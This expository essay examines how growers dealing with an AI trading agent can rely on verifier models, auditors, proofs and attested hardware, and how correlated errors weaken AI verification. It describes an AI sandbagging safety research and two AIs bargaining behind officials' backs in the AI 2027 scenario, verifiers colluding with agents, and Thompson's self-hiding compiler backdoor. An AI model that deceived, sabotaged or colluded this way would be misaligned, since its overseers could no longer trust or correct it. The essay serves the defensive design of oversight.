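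In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. Using models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. Across six leading models, it averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

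An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find more shared errors among models from the same developer. It also found more among accurate models, so replacing a group of mediocre verifiers with more accurate ones may make their remaining errors more alike. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Using a different type of system as the verifier may not solve the problem either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and AI models built specifically to make decisions.

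Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

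### A majority vote of five verifiers

Suppose the growers use five verifiers and accept an agent if at least three approve it. Each verifier passes 95% of honest agents and 10% of dishonest ones.

If the errors are independent, the chance that three or more verifiers wrongly pass a dishonest agent is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 9 in 1,000.

Now give the errors the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. A simple way to model this is to assume that all five verifiers reach the same verdict for the same reason 56% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. The chance of a false pass becomes

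0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.0086 = 0.060,

or 60 in 1,000. The last column uses the earlier formula for an agent's incentives.

| | Dishonest agents that pass, per 1,000 | How much of the deal's value a promise can cost before breaking it pays |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 100 | 89% |
| Five, independent errors | 9 | 99% |
| Five, correlation of 0.56 | 60 | 94% |

Five correlated verifiers are better than one, but the correlation removes most of the expected benefit. If the errors overlap because some dishonest agents are harder to catch than others, the five would pass about 88 dishonest agents per 1,000, instead of the simple model's 60. Adding more verifiers would hardly help, since even a hundred would pass at least 56 per 1,000 in the simple model. The real correlation could be higher or lower, because Hossain and colleagues tested judgments about answers, not about agents' promises. A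 company that could try its tricks on copies of all five models would look for one that they all miss.

Mixing strong and weak models makes the errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models also make more mistakes. On one set of questions, a mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies on their own. On a set of questions about safety, the mixed group did best, with 71.3%.

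The growers can do better by following up every fault that any verifier reports instead of taking a vote. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote discarded many correct minority answers because nothing in the votes showed which ones were correct. But a verifier that finds a 55-cent payment can point to it, and the bookkeeper can look it up. If the verifiers' errors were independent, about 23% of honest agents would face at least one false alarm, but most of those would take little time to clear up. Following up every report also makes collusion harder, because the agent would have to win over all five verifiers instead of three.

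The growers' programmer could plant faults in a sample program to see which ones all five verifiers miss. This would not reliably expose a verifier that was colluding with the agent, because the verifier could report every fault it recognised as planted and still omit the real one.

### The treaty AI in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, describes officials who accept a verifier they cannot check. The story's first verifier, an AI named Agent-3, does its job reasonably well. A company called OpenBrain uses it to monitor a more capable successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 cannot follow Agent-4's internal reasoning, but it discovers that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise is added to its network, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but each piece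 of evidence could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

In that ending, the United States and China later each depend on a superintelligence that does not share their people's goals. The two AIs propose a treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both and protect the interests of both countries. The officials agree, although the treaty is actually a bargain between the two AIs and the officials can only judge what Consensus-1 will do by asking them. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a separate scenario in which OpenBrain has two close American rivals. A reader's comment on it explains that its Consensus-1 lets one AI use at most 25% of the resources of space and another at most 50%, and people share out the rest.

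The story is not evidence that governments would act this way. Its officials could have made their agreement depend on things their own inspectors could check, such as the number of AI chips in each country. A second opinion from another AI would have helped little if that AI could also join the bargain.

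## Where trust comes to rest

The officials in *AI 2027* could judge one AI only by asking another. The growers have more options: they can hire an accountant, check a proof, demand an attestation and run a verifier model they choose. But each of these replaces trust in the trading company with trust in someone or something else. The growers' root of trust is whatever they rely on without checking further.

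| Route | What the growers no longer take the company's word for | What they still can't check | What might expose a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or certification body | The contents of records, code and instructions | The auditor's honesty and care, and what the auditor's paymaster wants to hear | A second auditor, or a planted error |
| Cryptographic or machine-checked proof | Which model wrote an order, or whether a program obeys a rule | Whether some mathematical problems are as hard as they seem, whether the checking software has bugs, and whether the statement covers what matters | A published attack, or a loss that the statement did not cover |
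| Attesting hardware | Which code is running | The chip maker's care with its keys, and who can reach the machine | Researchers who forge an attestation and publish it |
| Verifier model | What a search of the code or files turns up | How its makers trained it, and what it missed or left out | A planted fault, or a rival's model that finds more |

Solberg explains that Sable's verifier depends on three things from outside the proof, even though proofs seem to need the least trust. First, someone other than the trading company has to publish the cryptographic commitment to the weights and a hash of the model's other constants. Otherwise the company could choose the tables that the model calculates with. For an open model, anyone can recompute the published values, so a false one would be easy to expose. Second, the growers' laptop has to receive all of the text, including any instructions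 the company puts in front, and convert it into tokens itself. Third, the laptop has to supply the random number used for the model's random choices.

Proofs don't replace the auditor's judgment. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system that gives auditors zero-knowledge proofs of narrow facts, for example that an approved model processed approved data. The auditor still decides whether those facts amount to compliance with the law.

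The usual reason to trust a verifier model is that both sides can test it first. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier (2025) suggests that two people could each test a model in their own laboratories until they were satisfied that it was fair. Readers replied that finance has crooked auditors too, and asked how anyone would know that the makers had not built in a backdoor. The concern about backdoors is justified, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testing alone cannot find some of them.

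### A compiler that cheats

The growers' programmer may read every line of the pricing program, but the computer runs machine code that another program, called a compiler, produces from those lines. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how a corrupt compiler can add behavior that even a perfect reading of the source code would miss.

Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so each version translates the source of the next. A compiler can therefore retain information that no longer appears in its source. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol for a vertical tab. At first, a programmer has to write in the source that the symbol means character number 11. Once a compiler has been built from that source, the programmer can replace the number with the symbol, because that compiler already translates the symbol to 11.

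Thompson used the same method to plant a way into the Unix operating system:

1. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognised Unix's login program and added a second password, known only to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. Thompson then made the compiler recognise its own source too. Whenever it translated a clean copy of itself, it put both tricks back.
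3. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete the tricks from the source. Every later compiler would contain them, and no source code anywhere would show a trace.

The same attack would get past several of the growers' safeguards at once. A corrupt compiler could recognise the price check and make it accept 55 cents whenever an order number ended in certain digits. The auditor would find nothing wrong in the source. Recompiling the source with the same compiler would give the same machine code and hash, and the enclave would correctly attest to that hash.

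Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, and that flaws become harder to find at lower levels, down to the instructions built into the processor. Thompson also suggested, in a line printed above the lecture, that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. The growers therefore still have to trust people, but different ones, such as a compiler's makers, who have no stake in apples.

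### Comparing tools that different people made

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler found a partial answer, which his 2009 doctoral dissertation sets out in full. It requires a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the source code of the suspect one. This gives a new compiler whose machine code looks different but should behave as the source prescribes.
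2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way have translated the same source. A hidden trick makes the files differ unless the second compiler contains a matching one. The second compiler can have other bugs, and even other hidden tricks, as long as they don't affect this job. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and on a deliberately corrupted one, which the method exposed.

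The method shows only that the machine code matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source. It also needs compilers that always give the same output for the same input. But it makes an attacker's job much harder, because corrupting one compiler is no longer enough.

Proof verifiers suit this treatment very well because they return only yes or no, and two correct ones can never disagree. A bug in a single verifier can let a bad proof through. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits produced a zero-knowledge proof that it had beaten a Google result, and Google's verifier accepted it because of a bug. Google fixed the bug, and its own proof remained valid. The growers could run two verifiers written by different people, ideally on chips from different makers, and refuse any order on which the two disagreed.

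Comparison works less well for verifier models. Two honest models can reach different opinions about whether a trading agent is trustworthy, so disagreement doesn't show that either is corrupt. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right, since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

### When it is rational to rely on an expert

Thompson's standard of trusting only what one has made oneself would rule out nearly everything people know. The philosopher John Hardwig took up this problem in his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the others arrived at the published number. If people may believe only what they have evidence for themselves, none of the 99 may believe their own result.

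Hardwig argued that someone who has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim thereby has good reason to believe the claim. The bookkeeper needs grounds for thinking that the accountant is competent and honest, but does not need the accountant's evidence. It could even be irrational for the bookkeeper to insist on checking the claim personally, since the accountant would probably do it better.

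Hardwig held that when one expert relies on another, who relies on a third, the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The chain for the price floor does, because an accountant has compared the payments or a programmer has read the code. But nobody at the end of the chain has that kind of evidence about whether the trading agent will still keep its word in the fourth year, so the growers would be deferring to someone who is also guessing, however distinguished that expert is.

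Onora O'Neill, also a philosopher, was more worried about the checking itself. In the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill looked at the targets and audits that British governments had imposed on schools, hospitals and universities. Officials often chose indicators for ease of measurement, which gave professionals a reason to improve the indicator instead of the work. Professionals also spent time recording their work that they could have spent doing it. The public did not become noticeably more trusting, and O'Neill saw no reason to think the professionals had become more trustworthy.

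O'Neill also pointed out that a longer series of guarantees is no better than a shorter one unless it ends in a source that people have reason to trust. On this view, certifying the trading agent, licensing the certifier and accrediting the licensing body could all add paperwork without making anyone more honest.

The Gujarat experiment partly supports this and partly contradicts it. The old audits produced paperwork and little honesty, but better rules for auditors led to more honest reports and somewhat cleaner plants. So O'Neill's criticism applies most strongly to audits that measure whatever is convenient. O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, and favoured independent judgment by people with the time and experience to look properly. An accountant who knows the fruit trade would bring the growers closer to this than a management certificate would.

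### Four links at 95%

Suppose the growers' technical check catches a breach of the price floor only if four things are true: the chip's signing key is still secret, the compiler is honest, the auditor understood the program, and the rule in the program covers handling fees. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81.

A check that depends on four fairly reliable links therefore fails almost one time in five. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each link would have to be 98.7% reliable.

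Separate checks, by contrast, make a cheat more likely to be caught. If the growers have a second check with four links of its own, a cheat escapes only if both chains fail. Each chain has about a 0.19 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is about 0.034.

| Arrangement | Chance of catching the breach |
|---|---|
| One chain of four links | 81% |
| Two chains with nothing in common | 97% |
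| Three chains with nothing in common | 99.4% |
| Two chains that share one link | 93% |
| Any number of chains that share one link | Never above 95% |

The shared link could be the compiler. If it is corrupt, every check that depends on it fails. An accountant who compares the growers' bank statements with the contract adds more than a third technical check would, because the comparison doesn't depend on the chip, the compiler or the program.

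Checks can also fail together without sharing any equipment. Two auditors may hope for more work from the same client, and two verifier models may have learned the same blind spot. A company that intends to cheat can also study all the checks and look for one trick that beats them. The 95% figure might describe how often a link survives ordinary accidents, but an attacker targets the weakest link, and some attestations cost less than $1,000 to forge.

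The arithmetic also holds only if the checks address the same question. A proof and an attestation can both correctly confirm which model wrote an order without showing whether that model is disposed to sell the harvest data.

### What the proofs assume to be hard

Every proof of inference depends on the assumption that some calculation would take too long for anybody to do. For example, nobody should be able to find two sets of weights with the same hash. Mathematicians have not proved this for any hash function in use. A general proof that such functions exist would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.

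People believe these assumptions mainly because many able researchers have tried to break them and failed. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reproduces a draft from two years earlier that gave this reason for believing two well-known conjectures about how long certain problems take to solve, but described it as "not mathematical evidence". Both conjectures were disproved in October 2026. Like an auditor's reputation, such an assumption rests on a record of no known failures.

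AI refuted a more famous assumption the same month. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which three variables can satisfy. The hypothesis held that any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's new method needs about

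2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, where *C* is a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* works and the hypothesis is false.

But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.02 for 10,000 variables and 0.97 for a million. It reaches 0.32 only at 2^1000 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Attacking a hash function this way would mean writing its calculation as a 3-SAT puzzle, with variables for thousands of intermediate bits. If there were 10,000 variables and *C* were 1, the attack would take about 2^10,000 steps. Ordinary guessing finds two inputs with the same 256-bit hash in about 2^128 steps, which is already infeasible. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs that engineers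 already use for such puzzles.

The refutation does not affect the stated assumptions of the main proof systems either. The sumcheck part of Sable needs no hardness assumption, because its false-pass rate comes from counting the points where two formulas can agree. The rest of Sable depends on two hash functions, BLAKE3 and SHA-256. Solberg assumes that nobody can find collisions in them, and that BLAKE3's outputs are as unpredictable as random numbers when used as the laptop's challenges. FlashProve also uses hash functions. The older zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break.

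Sable hashes the weights with BLAKE3 and then hashes the results with SHA-256, so breaking either function could let a company pass off different weights. If the company instead published two separate commitments, each using only one of the functions, it could cheat only by finding different weights that matched both.

Other kinds of cryptography are more affected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new group of independent cryptographers, mentions that the refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. Governments are adopting these lattices to protect data and signatures from future quantum computers. Anthropic's models separately found a much faster quantum attack on them, at least for extremely large lattices. The group calculates that this attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations at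 the sizes in use. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use standards based on these lattices to do nothing for now, because rushed changes cause mistakes. CIRG expects the attack to improve, though, and recommends systems with parts that can be replaced quickly.

Some findings are still secret. The US National Security Agency announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing encryption at risk, but did not name the companies or the methods (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, writes that the discoveries came from OpenAI and Anthropic and were separate from the lattice papers. American agencies also said that recent advances posed no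 "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The agency advised listing and replacing public-key algorithms, which people use for signatures and for setting up encrypted connections. That suggests the danger is greater for attestations and auditors' signed reports than for proofs built on hashes. It is greatest for the growers' data, because someone could record their encrypted files now and read them years later, whereas a later breakthrough cannot undo a payment they have already received.

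*Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) argues that hash functions should resist AI better than lattices because they contain fewer patterns for it to find. Ben-Sasson helped invent a hash-based proof system and runs StarkWare, which worked on FlashProve, so the argument also favors the company's own products. But Ben-Sasson still recommends keeping alternatives ready so that not everyone depends on hashes. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI attacks could be useful, because if AI searches hard for weaknesses and finds none, people will have better reasons for confidence. CIRG thinks this has already happened to some extent for unstructured lattices, which Anthropic's models failed to weaken.

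### Whether AI agents can check everything themselves

An AI agent comes closer than any person to meeting Thompson's standard. It could write its own small compiler for Wheeler's test, read every theorem behind a proof system and write a second proof verifier before accepting an order. The growers would have to pay somebody to do each of these, so they would usually skip them.

That advantage is only a matter of degree. The agent would still run its compiler on a chip somebody else designed, and Thompson thought a well-placed flaw at that level would be almost impossible to detect. The agent did not check the training that produced its own weights, and its intelligence would not help it find the best-hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. It also depends on its operator for nearly all its information, so it cannot easily tell whether the operator has restarted it from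 an old copy or given it a false market report.

People can check some things that such an agent can't. A grower can stand beside the weighbridge, and an inspector can walk into a data centre and see who has the keys. When two agents need to know which machine is running the other, they may have to rely on these people.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to differ in kind from people, and think they may be able to judge one another's promises when people cannot. The theorem about backdoors doesn't rule this out for minds without a planted backdoor. But the present evidence points the other way, since even the best models still struggle to read the weights of small networks.

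But a proof protects the growers only if the company cannot do the calculation that is supposed to be infeasible. If the company's AI found a quick way to produce hash collisions and the company kept it secret, its false proofs would pass verification on every laptop and fool other AI agents that did not know the method.

### Making a wrong verifier pay

Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, distinguishes trust in a person from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and services will be reliable and predictable. A polite, helpful trading agent may encourage the growers to trust it as they would a person, when they need social trust instead. Schneier argues that AI can become a trustworthy service if governments require it to be one. That requirement would move part of the root of trust from the checker to the law.

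Courts have begun to move this way. Schneier reports in *Latest Essays* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. In a passage quoted in *A.I. and Liability*, he argues that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it, as it does a human agent. The seller of a verifier model would then be liable for a careless approval, much as an accounting firm might be. But liability depends on the verifier's duties. TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to test the breast implants, so the growers' contract should list exactly what their verifier must examine.

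A bond is more direct. The verifier deposits money with a bank and loses it to the growers if an agent that it approved breaks the promise. Suppose the trading company offers the verifier €50,000 to overlook a problem. If *d* is the chance that a breach comes to light and *B* is the bond, accepting the bribe is a bad bargain when

*d* × *B* > €50,000.

The growers see every payment, so they might detect a breach of the price floor 90% of the time, and a bond of about €56,000 would be enough. If they detected only 5% of data sales, the bond would have to exceed €1 million.

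Bonds also give honest verifiers a reason to check carefully. In the earlier example, where 70% of agents keep their promises and the false-pass rate is 20%, about 7.9% of approved agents break their promises. If the bond is €600,000, enough to cover the growers' whole loss, and every breach is discovered, the verifier expects to lose about €47,000 per approval. Cutting the false-pass rate to 5% would reduce this to about €13,000, so the verifier could spend up to €34,000 on a better check and still gain. The growers don't need to know the false-pass rate, because the verifier has to estimate it to set a fee.

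Someone must still decide whether a breach happened, so the growers end up trusting a bank and a court. That is usually easier than trusting a prediction, since the court only has to establish what the company paid last October. This arrangement would not help people who had released a superintelligence relying on a promise, because no court could collect from it and no payment could make up for the loss.

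A single deposit may also back many contracts. Suppose a verifier approves 1,000 trading agents and promises to pay €600,000 for each one that breaks its commitments. If 2% do so independently, the verifier owes about €12 million. If all 1,000 use the same compiler, or the same verifier model overlooked the same trick in all of them, the verifier could owe €600 million in one bad harvest. The growers should therefore find out how many other contracts depend on the same deposit, and whether the bank holds their own €600,000 separately.
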